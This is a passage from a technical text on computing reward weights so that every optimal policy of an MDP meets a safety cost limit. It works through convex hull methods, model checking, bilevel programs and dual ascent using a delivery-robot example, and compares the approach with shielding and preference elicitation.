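The penalty bounds for unsafe states can be computed from a few facts about the model, such as the range of the rewards and the time to failure, but they are often far too large. A designer who has the whole model can find the exact thresholds instead. Every algorithm for this repeatedly solves an ordinary MDP with fixed weights. The algorithms differ in which weights they solve for and in how much of the weight space they can classify as safe or unsafe from each solution.

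### Checking one weight vector

Solving the MDP at weights w produces one optimal policy. Another optimal policy may still be unsafe, so the check needs a second pass:

1. Solve the MDP with reward w·r. This gives the optimal value V\*(s) of each state, and the value Q\*(s, a) of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards.
2. Delete every action with Q\*(s, a) below V\*(s).
3. In the MDP that remains, find the policy with the highest expected cost.
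4. If this cost is at most d, w is safe.

An optimal policy takes only surviving actions in the states it visits, and every policy that takes only surviving actions is optimal, so step 3 finds the optimal policy with the highest cost. Finding the one with the lowest cost instead tests for weak safety. For the robot with four routes at λ = 25, the shortcut and the main road survive step 2. The highest collision probability among them is 0.10 and the lowest is 0.02, so 25 is weakly safe but not safe. Because of rounding errors, a program should also keep actions whose values fall just short of the maximum, which can only make the safety check stricter.

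If the reward has a single penalty, on the same cost that the constraint limits, the designer can find safe weights without a search. The linear program for the constrained MDP also returns λ\*, the dual variable of the cost constraint, and every penalty above λ\* is safe. The upper bound g(λ) is convex and has its minimum at λ\*, so its slope cannot be negative above λ\*. That slope is d − C(π) for an optimal policy π, so every optimal policy there meets the limit.

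The robot's linear program returns a penalty of 25 when the limit is 0.05. When the limit is exactly 0.02, g is flat between 25 and 150, so the program may return any value in that range. If it returns 150 and the designer adds 1, the penalty is safe, but the robot takes the detour and earns 5, whereas it would have earned 8 with a penalty of 26.

### Convex hull value iteration

Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and improves it by repeated updates. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, published in 2008, does the same for all weights at once. As Roijers and colleagues describe it, the algorithm stores a set of value vectors for each state and action, which together contain the optimal value for every choice of weights. One update of the set for action a in state s has three steps:

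1. For each possible next state, pool the sets of all its actions.
2. Multiply each pooled set by γ and by the probability of reaching that state, add the sets together, and add the reward vector of the action. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) spells out the arithmetic: the sum of two sets contains every sum of one vector from each.
3. Discard the vectors that no weights make optimal.

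At the busy road, for instance, the vectors list the delivery reward and the discounted collisions. Crossing at once gives (10, 0.1). Waiting gives (4.5, 0) from the chance that the road clears, plus 0.45 times some vector for a road that stays busy. If the busy state starts with the single vector (0, 0), its set develops like this:

| Round | Vectors for the busy road |
|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0.1), (4.5, 0) |
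| 2 | (10, 0.1), (9, 0.045), (6.53, 0) |
| 3 | (10, 0.1), (9, 0.045), (8.55, 0.020), (7.44, 0) |

The last vector in each round approaches (8.18, 0), the value of always waiting. The middle vectors are the values of policies that wait once or twice and then cross regardless. They lie on the straight line from (10, 0.1) to (8.18, 0), so in the limit the algorithm can drop them. The two remaining vectors tie at a penalty of 1.82/0.1, or about 18.2, the threshold found earlier from the inequalities.

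Policies inside the hull are never optimal, so the search for safe weights can ignore them. If the cost is not one of the reward terms, each vector needs an extra entry for it, and the algorithm has to keep vectors that tie on the reward terms. Otherwise it might discard the street past the school gate and keep only a harmless street with the same values on those terms.

The sets can become large. If an action leads to two possible states with 14 vectors each, step 2 produces 196 sums before any pruning. Roijers and colleagues also describe a method by Lizotte and co-authors for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It represents the value functions as piecewise linear splines, which saves time and memory. The method also extends to continuous states, but it works only for two objectives.

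### The smallest ethical weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar use this algorithm to solve their ethical embedding problem, in which every optimal policy must do as well as possible on the ethical terms. They prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* that a solution exists whenever some policy is best on both ethical terms at once, and that the two terms can share one weight, w_E. Only one number remains to be found:

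1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to weights of the form (1, w_E, w_E).
2. Pick out the policy π\* that is best on the ethical terms.
3. For every other policy on the hull and every state, find the w_E at which the policy ties with π\*. Choose w_E above the largest of these values.

Their example is the Public Civility Game. An agent walks to its goal and finds garbage in the way. It earns 20 at the goal and −1 for every other step. Throwing the garbage at another agent has a normative reward of −10, and pushing it into a bin has an evaluative reward of 10. The partial hull contains three policies:

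| Policy | Individual | Normative | Evaluative | Optimal for w_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Leaves the other agent alone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Pushes the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

Any w_E above 0.7 solves the problem. If the only constraint were not to throw garbage at anybody, any weight above 0.24 would be enough. The suggested value is 0.71, and an agent trained with it by Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to use the bin. A weight of 0.71 leaves little margin, since the best policy scores 2.294 and the runner-up 2.27. A lead of 0.1 would need a weight of at least 0.742.

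In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extend the method to several moral values in order of priority. The second value matters only between policies that tie on the first, and so on. The paper proves that for any such ordering, some positive weights reproduce it in a finite MDP, and that these weights need not be extreme. In its smallest example, an agent chooses among four actions with value vectors (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2), where the third entry has priority, then the first. The weights (10, 1, 100) make the right action, (4, 3, 8), optimal, but so do the less extreme weights (3, 1, 4).

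With several unknown weights, step 3 becomes a linear program. It minimises w·V(π\*) subject to

w·V(π\*) ≥ w·V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the hull,

with all weights positive and the weight on the agent's own goal fixed at 1. They tested it on a simulated car that must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians and, with lower priority, without driving over bumps. The hull had 14 policies. A car that cared only about arriving earned 10 on its own goal, and −20 and −7.5 on the two ethical terms. The ethical policy had the vector (6, 0, 0), and the weights 1, 0.75 and 0.55 made it the only optimum.

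Minimising w·V(π\*) is meant to find the smallest weights that work, but here it has no effect. The ethical policy's vector is (6, 0, 0) and the first weight is 1, so the objective is 6 whatever the other weights are, and the program may return weights that work but are not the smallest. If some harm were unavoidable, so that even the ethical policy had a negative total on the first priority, raising that priority's weight would lower the objective without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights avoids both problems.

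The closest recent treatment of the safe-weights problem is a journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). It again combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming, and uses the car example to show that the ethical behaviour depends on the order of the values.

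The linear program needs one change to handle a cost limit. Take a policy π on the hull that meets the limit, and compare it only with the hull policies that break it:

w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) + ε for every unsafe policy π′ on the hull.

Any weights that satisfy this condition are safe, since every unsafe policy on the hull has a lower return than π. Conversely, if w is safe, some hull policy that meets the limit is optimal at w and has a higher return than every unsafe one. Solving one linear program for each safe hull policy therefore covers the whole safe region. For the robot with ε = 0.1, the main road gives λ ≥ 26.25 and the detour gives λ ≥ 51, so the smallest safe penalty is 26.25.

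The margin ε holds only against policies on the hull. Suppose the robot has a fifth route with reward 8.9 and collision probability 0.06, just inside the hull. At λ = 30 the main road scores 7.4, the shortcut 7 and the fifth route 7.1. Checking only the hull gives a margin of 0.4 over unsafe routes, but the fifth route loses by only 0.3. A designer who wants a margin against approximately optimal agents also has to check the policies inside the hull.

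### Searching the weight space with a model checker

The convex hull can also come from a program that solves one MDP at a time, such as a probabilistic model checker, which computes probabilities and expected totals in a given model. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, use such calls to trace the best trade-offs between objectives to a chosen accuracy. Applied to safe weights, the search goes as follows:

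1. Solve the MDP at the corners of the allowed set of weights and record the value vector of each policy found.
2. For each weight vector, take the highest score among the recorded policies. This is a lower bound on the optimal score, made of flat pieces. Find the points where the pieces meet each other or the edge of the allowed set.
3. Solve the MDP at those points. If a better policy turns up, record it and return to step 2.
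4. If nothing better turns up at any of these points, the bound is exact everywhere. The optimal score is convex, so it cannot rise above a flat piece in the middle if it touches the piece at every corner.
5. Run the two-pass check at one point inside each piece, and keep the pieces that pass.

One point from the interior of each piece is enough because the same policies are optimal throughout that interior. The designer can leave out the boundaries between pieces, where additional policies tie for optimal.

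For the robot with four routes and penalties from 0 to 200, the search solves the decision process five times. The best route is the shortcut at λ = 0 and the detour at λ = 200. Their scores, 10 − 0.10λ and 5, are equal at λ = 50. Solving at that penalty finds the main road, which scores 7. The main road's score equals the shortcut's at λ = 25 and the detour's at λ = 150, and solving at those two penalties finds no better route. Of these three routes, only the shortcut breaks the safety limit, so the safe penalties are those above 25. A designer who wants only this threshold can skip the solution at 150, because a larger penalty never makes an optimal policy riskier.

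With two weights, the pieces are polygons. In the earlier battery example, the detour uses 3 units of battery, which is over the limit of 2, and the other routes use 1 each. Suppose b is the penalty per unit, λ ranges from 0 to 250, and b ranges from 0 to 1.

The four corners of this rectangle give the shortcut twice, the detour at (250, 0) and the back lane at (250, 1). The shortcut and the back lane tie at λ = 44.4. Solving at (44.4, 0) finds the main road, which scores 7.1 against their 5.6. The pieces of the new bound meet at six points: (25, 0), (25, 1), (150, 0), (200, 0.5), (200, 1) and (250, 0.75). Nothing better turns up at any of them, so the search ends after eleven solutions with this map:

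| Route | Optimal when | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | λ ≤ 25 | breaks the collision limit |
| Main road | 25 ≤ λ ≤ 200 and λ ≤ 150 + 100b | meets both |
| Back lane | 200 ≤ λ ≤ 100 + 200b | meets both |
| Detour | λ ≥ 150 + 100b and λ ≥ 100 + 200b | breaks the battery limit |

The weights are safe when λ is above 25 and below the larger of 150 + 100b and 100 + 200b. A battery penalty b above 0.5 can make the back lane optimal, because it lowers the detour's reward.

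### Certifying a whole box of weights

Sometimes the weights are uncertain, perhaps because different users will set them, and the designer wants to know whether every weight vector in some box is safe. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, deal with weights that are known only as ranges. Their method computes a set of allowed actions for each state instead of a single policy. The same idea gives a test for safety:

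1. Choose a reference policy ρ, such as the optimal policy at the centre of the box, and compute its value vector from every state.
2. Solve the MDP at each corner of the box.
3. In each state, delete the actions whose value Q\*(s, a) is below the score of ρ at every corner.
4. Find the highest expected cost that the remaining actions allow. If it is at most d, every weight vector in the box is safe.

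Checking the corners of the box is enough because Q\*(s, a) is convex in the weights and the score of ρ is linear. Q\*(s, a) minus the score of ρ is therefore convex, so it is largest at a corner. If it is negative at every corner, it is negative throughout the box.

For penalties from 100 to 200, the main road can serve as the reference. It scores 6 at a penalty of 100 and 4 at 200, while the shortcut scores 0 and −10, so step 3 deletes the shortcut. The remaining three routes have collision probabilities of at most 0.02, so the whole range is safe, even though the optimal route changes within it.

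If the test fails, the box may still be safe. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, the faster turn at each has a collision probability of 0.03, and the limit is 0.05. Some weights in the box favour the faster turn only at the first junction and the rest favour it only at the second, so each weight vector by itself is safe. The test keeps both faster turns, computes a risk of about 0.06 and fails. Splitting the box and testing each part can resolve this. For unknown transition probabilities, Mallik and Žikelić similarly aim to divide the parameter set into a region where the requirement provably holds and a region where it provably fails.

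The number of corners doubles with each weight, so a box with ten varying weights takes 1,024 solutions.

### Writing the agent's optimality into the program

The problem can also be written as a two-level optimisation problem, in which the designer (the leader) chooses the weights and the agent (the follower) responds with an optimal policy. We can turn this into a single-level program by replacing the agent's problem with the conditions for a policy to be optimal. These are that V(s) ≥ w·r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′) for every state and action, and that the policy takes an action only where this holds with equality.

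The second condition multiplies unknowns together, so the program is no longer linear. It also lets the solver choose which optimal policy the agent follows. If the designer asks for the smallest penalty that meets the limit, the solver can return λ = 25 with the main road, even though the shortcut is also optimal at that penalty.

To cover every optimal policy, we can add a small bonus η for each unit of cost. The weights w are safe exactly when, for some η > 0,

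best total of (w·r + ηc) ≤ best total of (w·r) + ηd.

If an unsafe policy is optimal at w, the bonus raises its total by more than ηd, so the inequality fails for every η. If all optimal policies meet the limit, each unsafe deterministic policy starts with a lower total than the optimal policies, and a small enough bonus does not make up the difference.

For a fixed policy π that meets the limit, this becomes a linear program with unknowns w, η and U(s):

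U(s) ≥ w·r(s, a) + ηc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′)U(s′) for every s and a,

Σ μ(s)U(s) ≤ w·V(π) + ηd.

When π is the main road and η = 1, the solutions are the penalties from 25.625 to 152.5. A smaller η brings the lower end closer to 25, and a larger η raises the upper end. The program has one constraint for each state and action, plus one, so it is about as large as the linear program that solves the MDP, and it can be solved without computing the convex hull. If it has no solution, the designer has to try another π. Every safe weight vector is a solution for some π, namely a policy that is optimal under those weights, so the hard part is choosing π.

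For large models, researchers replace the exact program with gradient steps on the leader's variables. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that tunes the transition probabilities, but its formula also applies to weights. The follower gets a bonus, scaled by β, for the randomness of its policy, so it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). This makes its best response unique and smooth. The leader's gradient is the direct effect of its variables plus the effect of the follower's change in behaviour. The second effect is the sum, over the states and actions of a trajectory, of the leader's gain from the follower's action times the gradient of the follower's Q, divided by β. For weights, that gradient is the expected total of each reward term after the action.

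For the four routes, the formula implies that the collision probability falls with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the routes' collision probabilities under the policy, divided by β. With β = 0.1, this rate is 0.016 at λ = 25 and about 0.0000004 at λ = 10. A designer who starts the search at 10 gets almost no gradient, although the threshold is not far away. Sharp changes like this also caused trouble in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, where a gradient method got trapped in local optima even though it knew the follower's true reward.

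Their comparison of six methods lists what each one needs. Five require the follower's true reward, which a designer who is writing the reward already has. One of the five also needs second derivatives, and two others need a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly.

The smoothing also gives the follower a single best response, so weak safety and safety coincide, but the result concerns an agent that randomises. With β = 1, the robot meets the limit of 0.05 for λ above about 27.4, while still taking the shortcut on up to 39% of trips. If its only alternatives to the shortcut were a hundred detours that earn 5 each, a robot with β = 2 would meet the limit with no penalty, because it would take the shortcut on only 11% of trips. An agent that maximises reward exactly would take the shortcut on every trip in that case.

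### Adjusting the penalty from measured violations

Dual ascent finds a penalty λ without solving for the whole weight space. The designer trains or computes a policy for the current λ, measures its expected cost C, and adds κ(C − d) to λ, where κ is a step size. If the result is negative, the designer sets λ to 0. This works like the multiplier update in the monitoring task, except that λ changes between training runs instead of while the agent operates.

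With κ = 100 and a starting penalty of 0, the penalty rises by 5 each round while the robot takes the shortcut, and reaches 25. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the shortcut, the penalty then cycles through 30, 27, 24, 29, 26, 23, 28 and 25. A designer who stops at an arbitrary round may therefore end up with an unsafe penalty of 23, 24 or 25. Smaller steps bring the values closer to 25, but the designer still can't tell which side they are on. The designer can instead take any penalty λ at which an exactly optimal policy met the limit, and increase it slightly. The new value is safe because a larger penalty never raises the cost of an optimal policy.

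*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a weighted reward of this kind. It warns that this reward ensures safety only once learning has converged to a solution, and that the key challenge is choosing λ and adjusting it well during learning.

Binary search is an alternative when each trial requires a full training run. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, use it in a game in which five agents gather apples and need 40 each to survive. Some gather efficiently and others do not, and agents can donate apples to a shared box. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the convex hull. Their procedure has three steps:

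1. Train a reference policy with an algorithm that puts the ethical reward strictly first.
2. Start from an interval of weights whose lower end is too small and whose upper end is large enough. Train agents at the midpoint, and accept the weight if their total ethical return is within 4 of the reference policy's.
3. Keep the half of the interval that contains the change from unacceptable to acceptable, and repeat until the interval is shorter than 0.2.

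Six rounds, starting from weights between 0 and 10, gave a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were, so each environment took seven training runs. The researchers then trained new agents independently with these weights. All five agents survived in 100% of episodes with two efficient agents and 98% with four, compared with 10% and 66% for agents trained without the ethical reward. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and hardly improved their ethical returns.

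This is much weaker than a safe weight region, because a trial tests only the one policy that a training run produces, within a tolerance, and does not test other optimal policies. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' formal definition of an ethical environment also requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) be ethical, which resembles weak safety. Binary search relies on every weight above an acceptable one being acceptable too. This is a theorem for a single optimal agent, but Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume it for several learning agents, which can settle into different equilibria.

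### How hard is the problem?

Checking one weight vector requires solving two MDPs, and computing a single penalty requires solving one linear program. Both take time polynomial in the size of the model. With several weights, the weight space can have far too many pieces to list, as in the shortest-path problems that Yang cites. Finding one safe weight vector may not require visiting many of these pieces, but finding the complete safe region does.

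Banihashem and colleagues study how to change individual reward entries as little as possible so that optimal policies are admissible, meaning that they avoid certain actions in certain states. They prove that even finding approximately the smallest change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time, and most researchers expect that none exists. They then use local search to solve an easier problem that approximates the original.

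Forcing the agent to follow one particular policy is much easier, because the conditions for a fixed policy are linear in the reward. As in the linear program above, the difficulty comes from choosing which admissible policy to aim for. Changing a reward entry is equivalent to weighting a term that is 1 for that state and action and 0 elsewhere, so finding the optimal safe weights with a margin is also NP-hard when every state-action pair has its own term. The theorem doesn't show that choosing three weights is hard.

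The timings of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for their 2023 algorithm show how fast the exact approach becomes expensive. They ran it on randomly generated grid worlds with one objective for each dimension of the grid. With seven cells along each dimension, the average times were:

| Objectives | States | Computing the hull | Finding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
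| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.006 seconds |

Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by 7, but the computing time grows faster, by a factor of about 8, then 14, then 25. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives tested, half finished within 10 seconds and 13 took more than 10 hours. Computing the hull takes almost all the time, so a designer who later reorders the moral values can reuse it and recompute the weights in milliseconds.

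## Do safe weights tell a designer which reward to write?

The algorithms so far return weights that keep every optimal policy within the limit. Before writing those weights into a reward, a designer has to accept four premises:

1. A limit on an expected cost captures the safety requirement.
2. The reward terms and the cost include everything that matters.
3. The model of the environment is accurate enough.
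4. The trained agent comes close to maximising its reward.

The next two sections cover the model and the trained agent, so this section assumes premises 3 and 4. Even then, there are competing methods, and this one leaves the designer with a choice that the safety limit does not determine.

### What the method replaces

The best argument for computing weights is that designers now often choose them by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. Eight described how the reward was designed. In all eight, the designers wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the agent drove well enough.

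Trial and error is a poor way to set a penalty for rare harm. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets λ = 10 and watches ten trips. The robot takes the shortcut every time, and there is a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 chance that the designer sees no collision and keeps the weight.

Knox and colleagues tested published rewards without training anything. They compared a successful drive, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Nine rewards allowed the calculation, and under seven of them the crash scored higher than staying parked. They also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still have favoured driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game,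 where this standard does not apply.)

Hand-tuning can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where they observed experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each state and action separately, although the agent maximises total reward.

Later work has tried to help the person tuning the weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a simulated lunar lander. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of video clips, with the landing an expert preferred marked in each pair. Six of them also saw a score between −1 and 1 that measured how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63%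 of attempts when the practitioners had seen the score and 20% when they had not. With such small groups, the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points. Practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

Language models now run the same loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. This saves labour, but each round still tests only the policies that training produced. The algorithms in the previous section provide a systematic way to tune such weights when the designer has a model of the environment and a cost limit, although *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) states that no systematic procedure exists.

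### Requirements, preferences and conflicts

Safe weights also separate what the designer requires from what the designer only prefers. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a cart that balances a pole. To reach its target, the cart must let the pole tilt so that it can pass under an obstacle that hangs over the track. They rank three classes of requirements: the pole must never fall or hit the obstacle, the cart should reach the target, and the pole should stay near upright as often as possible. An episode still counts as a success if the pole tilts uncomfortably, but not if it falls.

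In a hand-tuned weighted sum, enough comfort can make up for a fall. A designer who computes safe weights instead sets limits on falls and collisions, and can trade the other goals against each other within the region of safe weights. This separation between limits and trade-offs is lost once the designer hands over the reward, because no one can work out the limits from the weights alone.

An empty region of safe weights can reveal a conflict before anyone trains an agent. The region is empty either because no policy meets all the limits, or because some policy does but no weights guarantee that an optimal policy will, as with the market and the gravel track. A designer can tell these cases apart by solving the linear program for the constrained MDP, which has no solution only in the first case.

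A conflict between a safety limit and a preference does not empty the region of safe weights. If the obstacle hangs so low that the cart can't pass without dropping the pole, a cart that stays put still meets every safety requirement. Large enough penalties are therefore safe, but they produce a cart that never moves. To expose this conflict, the designer has to make reaching the target a constraint too.

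### Can a limit capture the requirement?

Berducci and Grosu require the user only to detect violations and choose a limit on their discounted probability. This works well for a handful of requirements, but they cite more than 200 for driving, and each added limit can leave the region empty.

Some familiar safety measures need rewriting first. Knox and colleagues describe the miles that a vehicle drives per collision, which people sometimes calculate from the reports that California requires. This is a ratio, whereas a constrained MDP limits totals. But "at most d expected collisions per expected mile" is the same as

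E[collisions − d × miles] ≤ 0,

so the designer can set the cost of each step to 1 for a collision, minus d for each mile, with a limit of 0. The rewritten limit inherits the faults of the ratio. It treats a scratch and a death alike, and a car can meet it by driving extra miles on an empty road. Other requirements, such as a limit on every single episode, need a larger state space before any weights can enforce them.

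Someone also has to choose the safety limit, and one that looks cautious can be too loose. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, a robot that makes 40 trips a day can average two collisions a day. The algorithm computes safe weights for this limit just as it would for a sensible one. A small change in the limit can also change the safe weights a lot. Lowering the limit from 0.02 to 0.019 raises the threshold for λ from 25 to 150 and moves the robot from the main road to the detour, which cuts its reward from 8 to 5. A designer who is unsure of the limit should therefore compute the region of safe weights for several limits.

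### What the certificate leaves out

The calculation can expose an omission from the reward, but not an omission from the cost. In the school-gate example, only the reward omits collisions, and the algorithm finds no safe weights when the two tied streets are the best available. If the cost also omitted collisions at the school gate, the algorithm would return a large safe region, and the robot could drive past the gate under a policy that had been proved safe.

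*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. One learned policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. If none of the quantities in that reward strongly penalised force, constraints on them would not have excluded this policy.

The same work examined two tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters, who also co-wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. So the fault was in the reward, and a better learning algorithm would not have fixed it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022)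 reports capability thresholds past which agents with a flawed reward suddenly do much worse by the true one. The guarantee for safe weights covers agents that maximise the reward exactly, which is the case where an omission from the reward matters most.

Watching the agent doesn't always help. The raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tabletop manipulation but only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success can depend on contact forces that video does not show.

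Designers have few tools for finding omissions in a reward function. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate rewards for driving except eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and described some of those as impractical in complex domains. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test environments that are likely to expose a flaw. In one of them, the autonomous car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A search for difficult-looking scenes would have missed this environment. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they do not show how well people would use the tests.

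Counting a harm twice causes a milder problem. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so it counts damage to the car twice. An algorithm that varies both weights accounts for the overlap and still returns safe weights. But neither weight alone is the full penalty for a collision, so it is hard to judge whether the numbers are reasonable.

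### Why not compute the policy directly?

A designer who can compute safe weights has a model of the environment, and can use that model to find the best safe policy directly with the linear program. For the four routes, that policy earns 8.75, while safe weights give at most 8. On this view, using safe weights adds an unnecessary step and lowers the reward.

Shielding poses a similar challenge because a shield blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs, whatever its reward. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines safe learning as finding an optimal policy that satisfies a formal specification, and shows how to train agents behind a shield.

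Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They first compute, for each state, a close upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from there. The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at the limit. At every step it chooses an action, or a mixture of actions, and a new budget for each state that might come next, under two rules:

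- The new budgets, averaged over what might happen, must not exceed the current budget.
- No new budget may fall below the computed bound for its state.

On the four routes with a limit of 0.05, the budget after a collision has to be 1 and the budget after a safe trip can be 0, so the average budget is the collision probability. The shield rules out always taking the shortcut, but it allows the best constrained policy, which mixes the shortcut with the main road and has a collision probability of exactly 0.05. The shield enforces the limit even at λ = 0.

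Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that decides from the current state and budget meets the limit, so the agent is also safe during training. They also prove that the best shielded policy comes close to the best safe policy. If even the lowest achievable risk from the starting state exceeds the limit, the designer learns this before training begins.

The shield also needs less information, because it uses only the transition probabilities that affect safety and no rewards. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, consider a robot that has to avoid a janitor and learns how much energy each surface takes only by driving on it. No one can compute safe weights there, because each policy's expected energy use is unknown. Junges and colleagues compute a set of allowed actions within which every policy is safe, and let the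 robot learn which policy in that set uses the least energy. They then exclude this policy, compute another set, and continue until the energy use is low enough or provably the lowest. Allowing every action that some safe policy uses could also allow unsafe policies. In their example, two actions are each safe when combined with other choices, but together they reach the bad state with probability 0.36, above the limit of 0.3.

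The argument for weights is that a reward still applies in environments that a policy doesn't cover. A policy for four routes doesn't specify what to do on a street missing from the map. A reward for deliveries with a penalty of 30 for a collision is defined on any map, so the designer can compute the weight on a small model and give it to a learning algorithm that trains in the whole city with camera images. A shield can be used there only if someone models the part of the city that matters for safety.

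However, the guarantee holds only for the small model. Suppose the city has a fifth route, a fast ring road with reward 12 and collision probability 0.12. At λ = 30, the ring road scores 8.4 and the main road 7.4, so the robot takes the ring road and breaks the limit, even though this weight was safe with four routes. With the fifth route, λ has to be above 40.

A weight λ that is safe in one environment remains safe in another if every unsafe policy there can be replaced by a less risky one that gives up less than λ in reward per unit of cost avoided. Checking this condition requires some knowledge of the new environment. When the environment is deterministic and unsafe policies are certain to fail, the bound based on the time to failure provides that knowledge. A single penalty, though often a very large one, is then enough for every environment with the same reward range, discount factor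 and longest time to failure.

### Choosing within the region

For the robot, every λ above 25 is safe. A designer has to pick one, and the limit gives no further help.

The smallest safe weight, which would interfere least with the other goals, is 26.25 when the required lead over the shortcut is 0.1. This weight is safe because of the routes that happen to exist. A trip that earns 10 would score above staying at home at any collision probability below 10/26.25, or about 0.38. Few designers who set a limit of 0.05 would accept that trade, and the ring road scores well because the weight allows it.

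A second idea is to choose the weight with the largest margin, meaning the largest gap between the best route and the best unsafe one. With the weight on delivery fixed at 1, the gap above λ = 150 is 0.1λ − 5, which grows without limit. If we instead scale the two weights to add up to 1, the gap approaches 0.10 as the weight on delivery goes to zero, so the largest margin belongs to a reward that ignores deliveries. Under that reward, a robot that could stay at home without risk would gain nothing by leaving. It is more useful to set a minimum margin. If the designer expects errors of up to 0.4 in comparing two routes, any λ above 30 is large enough, and the designer can choose among those values on other grounds.

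In simulated arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found a fairly wide range of weights that worked. Without an effort term, changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, but too large a weight on effort made the agent fail at the task. The delivery robot has a similar range, taking the main road for every λ between 25 and 150. The four-route model gives no reason to prefer 30 or 140, so the reason for choosing one has to come from outside the model.

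People's preferences are one such source. In Shi and Knox's framework, the designer starts from a task description and asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, such as short trips and few collisions. The designer then finds measurable quantities for these objectives and uses a graph of which quantities cause which to pick a subset that covers the objectives with few resources. Finally, the designer fits the weights by asking people about their preferences.

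Each question compares two invented trips. For the robot, the designer might first choose between a trip that earns 110 with a collision and one that earns 10 without. Preferring the safe trip means λ is at least 100. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and the method chooses questions whose boundaries pass through the centre of the remaining region. If λ lies between 0 and 200, eight questions narrow it to an interval shorter than 1. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the desired precision.

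Shi and Knox report no experiments to test this theoretical result, and their framework contains no safety limit. The result also depends on correct answers, because a mistaken answer permanently rules out the person's true weights.

Their method combines easily with the safe region. If a person prefers one trip to another, then w·x ≥ 0, where x is the preferred trip's totals minus the other's. The designer can add this inequality to the linear programs that compute safe weights. If the person's answers place λ between 40 and 60, the whole interval is safe. If they place it between 15 and 40, only the part above 25 is safe. If they place it between 10 and 20, no weight satisfies both the answers and the safety limit, because the robot should take the shortcut according to the person's own trade-offs. Then either the limit is stricter than the person wants, or the answers understate how bad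 a collision is. This combination seems the best use of the region, because the limit rules out weights that nobody should use and the designer can use the preferences to choose among the rest.

### Different rewards with the same optimal policies

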